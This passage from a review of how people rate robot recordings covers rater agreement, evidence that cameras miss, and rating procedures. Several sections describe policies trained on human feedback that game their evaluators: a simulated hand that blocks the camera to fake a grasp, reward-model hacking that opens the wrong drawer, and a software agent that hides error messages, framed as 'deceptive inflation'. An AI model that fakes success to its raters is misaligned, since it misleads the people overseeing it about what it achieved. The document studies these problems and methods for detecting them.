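Liu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the experts' scores with a formula that combined completion, smoothness, collisions and time. With weights set by hand, the formula's results had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the experts' average scores. The correlation rose to 0.90 after a computer adjusted the weights to match expert rankings of other recordings. On average, a single expert's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the other nine experts.

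The formula's success suggests that the experts agreed on what to look for and how to weigh the criteria. Having a common set of criteria probably helped. The annotators who named their own criteria for the toast task used 41 different labels.

Similar weights are not necessarily the right ones. For example, a restaurant owner might want a robot to lose far more points for hitting a glass than it did here.

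### Choosing the better of two attempts

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to choose the better of two robot videos, with no ties allowed. The annotators judged 200 pairs from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, and 200 from a simulation built to match a real two-armed robot. They did not know which policies they were watching, and the order of the videos was random. Their instructions listed four criteria: smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force.

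All three annotators chose the same video in 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80.0% of the others. These figures look low next to 95.4%, partly because three people had to agree instead of two. Three people choosing between two videos either all agree or split two to one. In a split, there are three ways to pick two of the annotators, and only one of those picks gives two people who agree. The average agreement between two annotators in the LIBERO set is therefore:

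0.785 + 0.215 × 1/3 = 0.857

Because the order was random, two people who guessed would agree half the time. An agreement of 0.857 therefore gives a kappa of (0.857 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.71. In the other set, agreement is 0.867 and kappa is 0.73.

These averages include some easy comparisons, because 67 of the 200 pairs in each set matched a success against a failure. Of the rest, 66 matched two successes and 67 matched two failures. Wang and colleagues give examples of how attempts with the same outcome can differ. In one pair, both robots put cream cheese in a basket, but one did so in one smooth movement and the other missed its first grasp. In another pair, neither robot took a block out of a box, but one reached for the block while the other only trembled in place.

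The totals set a lower limit on agreement for the harder pairs. In the LIBERO set, all three annotators agreed on 157 of the 200 pairs. Even if those included all 67 pairs with different outcomes, the annotators still agreed on 90 of the 133 harder pairs, or 67.7%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.57. In the other set, the lower limits are 69.9% and 0.60. The pairs with different outcomes were probably easier. If so, kappa for the harder LIBERO pairs was between 0.57 and 0.71, the value for all 200 pairs.

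The reliability of the majority verdicts also depends on whether the disagreement was spread over all the LIBERO pairs or concentrated in a few. If all the pairs were equally hard and the annotators erred independently, each annotator chose the better video about 92% of the time, and the majority was right about 98% of the time. But all three annotators would also agree on 78.5% of the pairs if 71% were obvious and they guessed on the other 29%, because three guesses agree a quarter of the time. In that case, the majority verdicts on that 29% would be random.

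Having more people judge each pair could distinguish these possibilities. If everyone is guessing, ten people will often split close to five and five, but if each person is right 92% of the time, that will almost never happen. Random verdicts on evenly matched attempts have little effect on a ranking of policies, since neither policy gains an advantage on average. They matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular attempt was better.

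### What decides a close comparison

The RoboArena evaluators had no list of criteria and decided for themselves what made one policy better than another. They had to explain their choice in writing, so their comments show what they valued.

Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies at random and gave the evaluator only their network addresses. The researchers call this procedure double-blind. The evaluator chose a task, arranged the scene and ran the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which was better and why.

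Only one evaluator judged each comparison, so the data can't be used to measure agreement between evaluators, but each evaluator's preference can be compared with their own progress scores. The preference did not match the scores in 11% of comparisons, or about 67. In these cases, the evaluator either preferred one policy despite scoring both equally or preferred the policy with the lower score.

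When two policies had equal scores, evaluators often preferred the one that had less trouble with the task. One evaluator chose a policy that finished on its first try over one that dropped the object and had to pick it up again. Another preferred a policy that moved decisively over one that seemed to get its result by chance after several attempts. In a drawer-closing task, the evaluator preferred a robot that went straight to the drawer over one that turned aside to some plastic food before closing the drawer. When both policies failed to put a cloth on a screwdriver, the evaluator favored the one that at least brought the cloth close to another object on the table.

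Evaluators also commented on things the instruction did not mention. One liked that a robot put an object down beside the bowl it came from, which seemed the more natural place. Another marked a robot down for repeatedly grabbing a cup it had already put on the table.

Some of these preferences have a clear practical basis. A robot that needed several attempts may well fail next time, and one that keeps grabbing a cup may knock it over. The preference for speed is harder to justify on every task. One evaluator preferred a policy with "effective and rapid movements" to a sluggish one that also succeeded, but a slow robot might be better for handling glass.

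Atreya and colleagues checked the rankings against a larger set of scores. After each comparison, they had the evaluator run the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and ranked the policies by their average progress scores. The ranking from the pairwise preferences matched this one better than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The evaluators' preferences and scores therefore lead to similar rankings, but this agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct. The same evaluators supplied both, and a shared liking for fast robots could affect the two in the same way.

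### Scoring an agent while it learns

People may be less consistent when they score behavior continuously as it happens. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analyzed feedback from 50 people who had watched simulated agents learn three games: bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek. Each person watched bowling for five minutes and each of the other games for ten, and rated the agent's behavior on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The agent learned from these ratings while it played, so its behavior kept changing.

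Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to arrange short segments of play on a map, with similar segments close together, and colored each segment by its rating. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the same person often gave neighboring segments very different ratings. The pattern was less clear in bowling, where the picture changes little.

Ji and Chen think the raters' standards changed as the agents improved. For example, a rater might reward an agent for exploring at first but mark it down for exploring later, when it should be heading for the treasure.

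The maps do not measure agreement, and what they show could have other explanations. An image-recognition model may treat two segments as similar even though the agent is approaching the treasure in one and leaving it in the other. People also need time to react, so a low rating may be a response to something that happened a second earlier. Showing people the same segments again later, outside the game, would test more directly whether their ratings change.

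The training results give some support to the idea that people's standards shift. Ji and Chen compared each person's ratings within periods of about five seconds and turned them into preference labels, treating differences smaller than 5% of the scale as ties. With high-quality feedback, reward models trained on these preferences produced better agents than models trained to predict the raw ratings. This result would be expected if a person's standard stays about the same for a few seconds but changes over several minutes.

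Anyone who collects numerical scores for a robot during training could have the same problem. If raters become stricter as the robot improves, their scores may stay flat and hide the improvement. Comparing old and new recordings in random order would avoid this.

### Why raters agree more about robots than about surgery

The table puts the main results beside two from surgery. The last column gives either a kappa for two raters or an ICC for a single rater. These are different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

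| Study | What raters judged | Published result | Kappa or ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Toyota team | Success on real robots | 2.31% discrepancy | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Success in simulated kitchens | 95.4% agreement | 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues | Quality from 1 to 10 | ICC of 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two robot videos | 78.5% and 80.0% unanimous | 0.71 and 0.73 |
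| Grüter and colleagues | Satisfactory view in gallbladder surgery | 71% agreement | 0.42 |
| Gates and colleagues | Residents' operating skill | ICCs of 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.47 |

One likely reason for the difference is the length of the recordings. The 6,000 scored recordings in *Eval-Actions* last about 12 hours in total, or roughly seven seconds each, while the gallbladder raters watched full-length operations. A rater can keep a whole seven-second attempt in mind and is unlikely to become distracted.

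Robot tasks also tend to end in a state that is easy to describe and see, such as a cup standing upright or a ball sitting in a box. The gallbladder raters had to decide whether a surgeon had cleared away enough tissue to be certain that nothing was hidden underneath. They had written criteria too, so criteria alone do not explain the difference. For raters to agree, the criteria have to refer to something they can recognize without much interpretation. Even in the Toyota check, discrepancies were more common for the detailed questions than for overall success.

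The robots' recorded attempts also vary more in quality than the surgeons'. More than a third of the attempts in *Eval-Actions* and 42% of those in the simulated kitchens failed, while most surgeons in research videos can do the operation. If the standard deviation of real quality in *Eval-Actions* had been half as large and the experts had made the same errors, the ICC for one expert would have been about 0.65 instead of 0.88.

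Success labels will also become less informative as robots improve. Suppose a policy fails in only 1% of its rollouts, and the two kitchen annotators still independently mislabel 2.4% of successes and 2.4% of failures each. They would still agree on 95% of the rollouts, but kappa would fall from 0.91 to 0.28. About 70% of the rollouts each annotator labeled as failures would be successes.

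## What a recording leaves out

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's judgments of videos of its behavior. The hand moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that people watched from a single viewpoint. From there, a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

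### Why training rewarded the appearance

In the training method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of a policy acting in a simulation. The person picks the better clip, or says that the two are equally good or can't be compared. These judgments train a reward model, whose scores train the policy. In the experiments, contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and usually answered within three to five seconds. For each of eight simulated robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough for the system to learn from.

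If people rate a clip of a hand covering an object as highly as a clip of a real grasp, the reward model learns to score the two equally. Covering the object takes only rough positioning, while grasping it takes fine control of the fingers, so the policy is likely to learn to cover the object first. Switching to grasping would then earn little extra reward.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That doesn't account for a misleading camera view, which favors the same clip every time. People can mark two clips as incomparable, but someone misled by the view sees no reason to. The system also drops incomparable pairs from its data, so a policy that visibly hides its work isn't penalized for it in those pairs.

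Training can encourage a false success even if it looks worse than a real one. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet, using scores from the reward model Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures did not change significantly.

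Luo and colleagues explain that most failed attempts make little progress and score very low. Opening the wrong drawer scores much higher, so training replaces some of those failures with wrong-drawer failures and others with successes. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials while successes rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. The reward model scored wrong-drawer failures too high even though the wrong drawer was in plain view. Training would similarly reward a failure that the recording didn't show, and a developer who checked only whether the success rate was rising would not notice.

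### Rater error and missing evidence

A rater makes an error when they overlook or misread evidence in the recording, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and didn't notice it. Evidence is missing when two different outcomes produce the same recording. Replays, breaks and extra raters can reduce errors, but they can't restore missing evidence.

| What is missing | Two outcomes that may look the same | What could tell them apart |
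|---|---|---|
| Depth | The gripper is around the ball, or in front of it | A second camera |
| Contact and force | The gripper holds a glass gently, or almost breaks it | A force sensor |
| A hidden part | The peg is fully seated, or stuck partway down the hole | A gauge |
| Events outside the frame | A trainee chose the next step, or a supervisor suggested it | A wider view with sound |
| What happens next | A cup stands firmly, or is about to tip over | A longer recording |

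It isn't always clear whether a recording lacks the evidence or viewers overlooked it. A very careful viewer might have noticed something odd about the simulated hand even without the white lines. One way to find out is to establish the real outcome by other means, then ask raters to look for any sign of it in the original recording. If nobody can find one, the evidence is probably missing from the recording.

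Evaluators can also decline to judge such recordings. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of robots, excludes source clips when a hidden object or unclear contact makes the outcome impossible to assess. This is sensible for choosing test material, but excluding unclear attempts can distort a policy's measured success rate. Suppose that in 100 attempts raters can see 60 successes and 20 failures, and that of the 20 they can't judge, 5 succeeded and 15 failed. Leaving out the unclear attempts gives a success rate of 75%, when the real rate is 65%.

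### What the rater sees and what the rater infers

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of training on incomplete evidence. In their model, a rater sees a recording and considers what might have happened. The rater gives each possibility a probability and judges the recording by the average:

apparent value = sum of (probability of each possibility × its value)

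Standard preference training treats the rater as having seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favors the policy that looks best to the rater, regardless of how good it actually is.

Suppose holding an object is worth 1 and not holding it is worth 0. When the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object, the recording looks the same in both cases. A trusting rater assumes an 80% chance that the gripper is holding the object, and a skeptical rater assumes 20%.

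| What the robot does | Real success rate | Apparent value, trusting rater | Apparent value, skeptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps in plain view | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Blocks the view without grasping | 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Grasps while blocking the view | 90% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The trusting rater scores blocking the view without grasping higher than an open grasp that works 60% of the time. It scores the same as a hidden grasp that works 90% of the time, so the policy earns no extra reward for learning to grasp.

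Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that looks better than an alternative and also leads the rater to overestimate it by more. The definition doesn't require intent, since training reinforces whatever behavior got good ratings.

With the skeptical rater, training instead favors the grasp in plain view, even though the hidden grasp succeeds 30 percentage points more often. The robot succeeds less often so that the rater can see its successes. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to explain past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

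They prove that if training selects a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that really is best. The proof assumes that a given course of events always produces the same recording.

The paper's own examples involve a software agent that can hide error messages or print long logs the user would rather not read. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion the theory predicted. For the long logs, the theory's predictions were wrong in four of the tested settings.

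A rater who knew exactly how a policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. In the example, that rater would value the empty gripper at 0 and the hidden grasp at 0.90, even though the recordings look the same. Real raters can't know a policy that well, especially while training keeps changing it.

### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could apply the rater's verdict to that event instead of the real one. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the simulated hand. If a person praised the hand because they thought it was holding the ball, the praise shows that they value grasping, and the system should reward grasping from then on.

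This doesn't always work, because the same verdicts can fit several sets of values. Write a for the value of holding the object and b for the value of not holding it. If the trusting rater gives every blocked view a score of 0.80, all the developer knows is that

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8

The correct values, a = 1 and b = 0, fit this equation, but so do a = 0 and b = 4, which would train the robot never to grasp anything. Recordings in which the rater can clearly see whether the robot held or dropped the object would show which pair is correct.

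Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. Roughly, developers can recover what a rater values if the rater's beliefs about the recordings, taken together, cover everything that can vary in the task. In one of their examples, a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in a program, so the feedback doesn't show whether the reviewer considers flaws bad. Adding a program in which the reviewer notices the flaw makes this clear, even though the reviewer still misses the first one. By analogy, raters who will judge partly hidden grasps should also judge some grasps that visibly fail.

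There is little evidence that such corrections work. Lang and Forré offer only theory. Lang and colleagues tried a correction in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, and they attribute one of those successes to luck.

The correction also needs a model of the rater's beliefs, and the training system needs data on what really happened, such as a simulator's internal state or readings from a contact sensor. A developer with a sensor that can detect a real grasp could simply show the rater its readings.

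The reward model may have less information than the rater, too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model with no memory of earlier observations can't distinguish situations that look the same now. For example, if a robot puts a cup behind a box, only the earlier frames show where the cup is. The paper proposes building up an estimate of the hidden situation over the whole trajectory, which helps only if the camera captured the evidence earlier in the recording.

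### After the clip ends

A short clip may end before the consequences of an action are clear, so the rater has to guess what the robot would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two clips of a self-driving car. In one, the car takes a short route along the edge of a cliff, and in the other it takes a longer route well away from the edge. The short route is better for a car that always drives perfectly, but worse for one that sometimes swerves.

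Two raters can see everything in both clips and still disagree because they expect different things of the car. In a simplified version, the risky route leads to a choice between a winning move and a losing move, and the loss is as large as the gain. The risk is worth taking only if the agent would choose the losing move less than half the time.

Dandekar and colleagues also found in an experiment that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In separate simulations, training usually worked best when the rater's beliefs about the agent's abilities were close to the most accurate ones, and assuming that the agent would act perfectly often gave worse results.

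Longer clips would leave raters less to guess. Telling them how often the current policy fails might also help, but it would create the kind of expectation that evaluators try to avoid by hiding policies' names.

### What joint data and camera images each miss

A sensor in the fingers might have detected the false grasp easily. But logged signals have gaps too, and *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured some of them in simulation. A two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi slightly varied the object's position, angle and friction so that some attempts would fail naturally. An automatic check used the robot's joint data to flag apparent successes, and the simulator recorded the real outcomes.

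For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes flagged as successes. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed. He trained two detectors to find the failures. One used statistics on how fast the joints moved, and the other used the position and visible size of the object in the final camera image. The table gives the detectors' results on 150 test episodes per task, with counts calculated from the published rates.

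| Task and evidence | Failures found | Real successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer, joint data | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 |
| Cube transfer, camera image | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 |
| Peg insertion, joint data | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 |
| Peg insertion, camera image | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 |

Bedi explains that a failed transfer changes the weight on the arm, which affects how the joints move. A peg that misses its socket has less effect on their movement. At these rates, a developer who used joint data to clean flagged insertions would get a training set in which about 17% of the supposed successes were failures, compared with about 3% using the camera image.

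The joint-data results are probably too good. The simulator had no sensor noise, and the detector relied on differences in joint speed of about one part in a thousand, which are probably too small for a real robot's sensors to measure. The program controlling the arms also received the peg's true position and steered toward it, so the arms moved differently when the peg had shifted. The detector could use that difference, which another policy might not produce. Bedi used only one random seed, and with 48 failed insertions in the test, the 95% confidence interval for the 65% result runs from about 50% to 77%.

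The 94% shows that the final image contained enough evidence to identify most of the failed insertions. A real camera might not capture that evidence if the socket hides the end of the peg. No people rated these episodes, so the 94% doesn't measure how many failed insertions a human rater would notice.

### Scoring the same work in person and on video

*Are Video Recordings Reliable for Assessing Surgical Performance?* (Frithioff, Frendø and colleagues, 2023) compared hands-on scoring of surgical work with scoring from video recordings. Eighteen residents drilled away bone behind the ear on 3D-printed models and cadavers, and three experts scored the finished results both ways. The average agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.60 in person and 0.58 on video.

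These two figures show that the experts agreed with each other about equally well in both settings. Some experts' scores still changed with the setting, and those changes accounted for 8.1% to 9.1% of the variance. Frithioff and colleagues therefore recommend scoring everyone in person or everyone on video. The experts were judging finished work, which stays still and can be filmed closely, so the comparison doesn't test how well video conveys force or timing during an operation.

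Chevallay, Liot and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and validation of a competency assessment tool for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, compared judgments of whole operations. Fifteen residents removed 42 gallbladders. The supervising surgeon scored each operation immediately afterward, and two other surgeons scored the video without knowing who had operated. Across 27 items, the ICC for the three raters ranged from 0.446 to 0.829. The description of the method mentions both the ICC for a single rater and the ICC for the average of three, so it is unclear which one these figures are. If they are for the average, the range for a single rater is 0.21 to 0.62.

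The two items with the lowest reliability concerned the resident's knowledge of the instruments and of the procedure. Chevallay and colleagues suggest that this was because the videos had no sound, so the reviewers couldn't hear residents ask for instruments. The reviewers could not score the item on interpreting an X-ray of the bile ducts because the recording did not include it.

Missing evidence doesn't explain every difference between the raters. On the OSATS form, the supervisors' scores averaged 3.68, one video reviewer's averaged 3.75 and the other's averaged 4.26. The two reviewers watched the same videos, but their averages were 0.51 apart, compared with 0.07 between the first reviewer and the supervisors.

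Raters can also agree closely while knowing that a recording leaves out evidence. In *Video-based assessment (VBA) of an open, simulated orthopedic surgical procedure* (Al-Hubaishi, Hillier and colleagues, 2023), five surgeons scored videos of four residents repairing broken forearms on cadavers. The ICC was 0.832, though with so few residents the confidence interval ran from 0.247 to 0.988. In interviews, the surgeons complained that the sound was poor and they couldn't tell how much help a resident had received. The single overhead camera also missed body language and how the resident worked with the assistant. Most of the surgeons were unwilling to judge from these videos whether a resident was ready to practice.

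The same surgeons valued being able to replay a moment they had missed. Video can therefore help raters catch things they would have missed live, but it also leaves out evidence that someone in the room would have. To make up for that, an evaluator could have the person beside the robot note anything the camera can't show and give those notes to the raters.

### When the video itself is wrong

Robotics researchers increasingly test policies using world models, which are learned models that predict what will follow from a robot's actions, often as video. This avoids running a robot, but a rater's verdict is useful only if the video ends as the real attempt would have. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behavior, calls this property outcome preservation. If the world model predicts success where the robot would have failed, the policy looks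 better than it is.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 15 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm in a cup-moving task and had a world model generate a video of each. Three volunteers, who did not know the real outcomes, labeled each clip as a success, a failure or unclear. By majority vote, they labeled 8 of the 15 as successes.

The volunteers agreed too closely to have been guessing. Their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, and nobody ever chose "unclear". They apparently described the videos correctly, but the videos were inaccurate records of the behavior.

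The volunteers also saw generated video of five sequences that had succeeded on the robot. They called three of these (60%) successful, compared with 53% of the failing sequences. At those rates, a policy that succeeds half the time on the robot would appear to succeed in 57% of its videos, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed in 59%. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few clips, but such videos would be nearly useless for ranking the two policies.

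Xu and colleagues then altered successful action sequences, ran the altered versions on the robot to record whether they succeeded or failed, and trained the world model further on them. In the new videos, the volunteers judged all five successful sequences to be successful and none of the 15 failing ones. With only 15 failing sequences, the true rate of judging failures as successes could plausibly be as high as about 22%.

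Some false successes leave visible signs. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) gives an AI judge instructions that could also help human raters. The judge must not accept an attempt just because the final frame looks right, and must credit progress only while the gripper is touching and moving the object. If an object moves when the gripper is only near it, the attempt doesn't count. A judge can use these rules to detect physically implausible successes, but not a convincing video of a grasp that would have failed. Detecting that requires comparing the video with what happens when a real robot performs the same actions.

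## Trials of training, panels, rubrics and other rating procedures

Extra cameras and sensors can supply missing evidence, but they can't correct a rater who is unusually strict or who overlooks a collision in plain view. Surgical educators, sports federations and robotics researchers have tried to reduce these errors by changing how people rate.

### Training raters to a common standard

Two surgeons who watch the same stitch may disagree because a 3 out of 5 means different things to them. In frame-of-reference training, the trainer gives raters a common standard by defining the terms on the form and giving examples of performances that deserve each rating. Woehr and Huffcutt reviewed research on rater training and found this method more effective than three others. Researchers have also found that it improved agreement on several forms for observing clinical work.

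The results for surgical skill are less clear. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* reports a randomized trial of 47 surgeons, in which 24 watched a seven-minute training video and 23 did not. All then scored ten videos of trainees, from medical students to third-year residents, stitching and tying a knot on a plastic model. The training was concrete, defining unnecessary force, for example, as gripping the skin edges too roughly or jamming the needle through without following its curve.

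| Rating method | ICC without training | ICC with training |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on a 10-centimeter line | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Ten-item checklist | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Global rating scale | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Reliability was higher with training on all three, but the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, and the trial found no significant effect. Average scores hardly changed.

This result is weak evidence that training has no effect. The researchers estimated that each surgeon would have needed to score about 60 performances, instead of ten, for the trial to have enough statistical power. Checking whether the intervals overlap is also a crude test, because both groups scored the same ten videos and an unlucky choice of videos would probably have lowered both ICCs together. If the gains were real, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.90 with the marked line would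 take four trained surgeons instead of eleven untrained ones.

Trained raters can still disagree widely. In *Crowdsourcing assessment of surgeon dissection of renal artery*, experts who had received a training module scored videos on the GEARS scale with an ICC of only 0.38. The study had no comparison group of untrained experts, so it doesn't show whether the module helped.

Some evaluators screen raters instead of training them. For *RobotArena ∞*, a benchmark separate from RoboArena, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had online workers compare videos of simulated robots. Workers first had to judge at least eight of ten test pairs correctly, which someone choosing at random would do only about 5% of the time. The test pairs had obvious winners, so passing shows that a worker was paying attention but reveals little about how well they judge close comparisons.

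### Panels that drop extreme marks

A gymnastics panel limits how much any one judge can affect the result. Under FIG's *Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), the rules for men's artistic gymnastics, seven judges mark execution at world championships and the Olympics. The final mark is the average of the middle three.

The table shows how this works with invented marks for a routine that deserves 8.5.

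| What happens | Marks, in order | Average of all seven | Average of the middle three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, independent errors | 8.3, 8.4, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.6, 8.7 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| One judge adds a point to an 8.4 | 8.3, 8.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.6, 8.7, 9.4 | 8.64 | 8.57 |
| The three lowest judges each add a point | 8.5, 8.6, 8.6, 8.7, 9.3, 9.4, 9.4 | 8.93 | 8.87 |
| All seven miss a 0.3-point fault | 8.6, 8.7, 8.7, 8.8, 8.9, 8.9, 9.0 | 8.80 | 8.80 |

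The rule halves the effect of one inflated mark but doesn't remove it. The 9.4 is dropped, but the 8.4 the judge would otherwise have given is also missing, so the middle of the panel moves up. A mark of 10 would have had the same effect as 9.4, so a judge gains nothing by exaggerating further. This helps protect against national bias, but less so when three judges err in the same direction, because one of their marks then reaches the middle. The rule doesn't correct an error that all seven judges make.

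Dropping extreme marks can discard the accurate ones. Suppose a routine deserves 8.0, but only two of the seven judges notice a fault worth 0.5 points. Those two give 8.0 and the other five give 8.5. The rule drops both 8.0s and produces a score of 8.5, while a plain average would have been 8.36.

Mercier argues in the Olympics.com interview that a large panel's score comes close to the true quality of a routine because different judges miss different deductions. But every missed deduction raises the mark, so even a large panel can score a routine too high.

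Dropping the two highest and two lowest of seven marks protects against biased judges, but it reduces precision when no judge is biased. If the judges' errors are random and follow a bell curve, averaging the remaining three marks is only about as precise as averaging the marks of six judges.

FIG has tried other safeguards. Its *Appendix to the CoP 2017-2020* describes a separate score from two reference judges, but the current men's panel no longer includes them. In aerobic gymnastics, FIG's rules for six-judge panels average the middle two marks, or count all six if the middle two are too far apart. Counting all six is defensible because a divided panel has no obvious outlier, but it gives a biased judge more influence when the judges disagree most.

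### Checklists, global scales and pairwise comparison

The surgeons in Maniar's trial used all three rating methods on the same videos, so their ratings can also be used to compare the methods. Without training, the global scale had an ICC of 0.61 and the checklist only 0.33. The early trial of the Toronto examination also favored global ratings. However, Maniar's surgeons completed all the forms after a single viewing, so their answers on one form may have influenced their answers on the next.

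Rating items written for a particular operation might reduce differences in strictness between raters. In the gallbladder study by Chevallay and colleagues, the two video reviewers' average scores differed significantly on the general OSATS form and on a scale scored by marking a line, but not on the part of the form written for gallbladder removal. But the reviewers could still have disagreed about individual residents, even with similar averages.

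Comparing recordings in pairs avoids differences in strictness, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same winner. The main drawback is the number of comparisons needed. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyzed 101 sets of pairwise comparisons from several disciplines and found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. An earlier analysis of 49 education datasets by Verhavert's group suggested 10 to 14 per item for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison covers two items, so ranking 100 recordings would take 500 comparisons at ten per item and 1,300 to 1,850 for a reliability of 0.90.

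Comparing each recording 26 to 37 times takes a lot of watching. If raters scored each recording that many times instead, the average score would reach a reliability of 0.90 even if a single score had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26. Many scores from single surgeons are more reliable than that. Scores also give some idea of how much better one recording is than another, which comparisons don't record. The number of comparisons needed could be different for video, since Verhavert's group studied educational assessments.

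Software can use earlier results to choose each new pair, which supporters say reduces the number of comparisons needed. But Kinnear and colleagues cite evidence that choosing pairs this way inflates the usual reliability estimate. A more transparent check is to split the raters randomly into two groups, calculate scores from each group's comparisons and correlate the two sets of scores. This tends to underestimate reliability, because each set uses only half the data.

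Researchers have also had both a crowd and experts make pairwise comparisons of short segments of surgical tasks. They trained a separate model on each group's preferences, and the two models' scores for whole tasks correlated at 0.84 or higher. The crowd's preferences therefore contained much of the same information as the experts', but the correlation doesn't measure how closely individual raters agreed.

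### Hiding identity and mixing the order

Raters who don't know who is performing can't be influenced by that person's reputation. The videos in Maniar's trial showed only the trainees' gloved hands. Jangir and colleagues hid which policy had produced each video and started both simulated robots from identical conditions. Nationality is harder to hide in live gymnastics because FIG rules require a national emblem or other identification on the gymnast's singlet.

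Raters can still pick up someone else's opinion from a video that hides the performer's name. *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment* tested a form for rating how independently a surgeon had operated. The researchers considered whether raters had simply adopted the supervising surgeon's opinion, which would have made them agree more without making them more accurate. They thought scrub nurses were especially likely to do this, but saw no sign of it because the nurses' scores were about as reliable on this form as on general rating scales.

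The same study did not randomize the order of its videos. The researchers thought this made little difference, because some raters scored the third video lower than the second. That is weak evidence, since it rules out only an order effect strong enough to make every rater's scores rise from one video to the next.

Showing all raters the videos in the same order is risky because they can make the same error and still agree. Suppose every rater becomes 0.1 points stricter with each successive video. By the tenth video, they all score 0.9 points too low but still agree perfectly. If each rater watches in a different random order, the same change in strictness makes their scores disagree, and averaging the scores reduces the error.

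### Pointing out details that people overlook

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) began *FARPLS* by asking 12 people to compare videos of a robot moving cans and explain their choices. Participants had trouble settling on criteria, and some found the work tedious. One didn't notice a minor collision between a can and the table.

The researchers then built FARPLS, an interface that shows two videos side by side with buttons for jumping to collisions, the pick-up and other key moments. Charts show when an attempt is unusual, such as when the robot took a much longer path than average. The system starts with varied pairs so that people see the range of behavior early. It also repeats some pairs, praises people who give the same answer again and suggests a break to those who don't.

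To test FARPLS, the researchers randomly assigned 42 people to use either FARPLS or a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person labeled 105 different pairs of videos and 10 repeated ones. The robot had succeeded in every video, so people had to judge how well it had done the task.

| Result | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
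| Average total labeling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Average time per pair | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, total time and boredom were all statistically significant. If each person has a usual answer for every pair but sometimes gives the other one by mistake, the consistency results, excluding ties, would correspond to mistakes in about 12% of labels with the plain interface and 6% with FARPLS.

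The study had no independent record of which attempt was better, so it could not show whether the more consistent answers were also more accurate. The gain in consistency may have come partly from easier pairs, since FARPLS chose which pairs to show while the plain interface drew them at random. FARPLS's reminders may also have made people more careful. The researchers did not test the parts of the system separately.

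FARPLS did give people information they might otherwise have lacked. Of the 21 people who used the plain interface, 14 had not considered contact force and 18 had not considered power use, neither of which is directly visible on video. Yet when asked whether they might have overlooked important details, the two groups gave almost the same average answer, 4.0 and 3.9 out of 7, so people may not know how much they are missing.

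### Asking for a written reason

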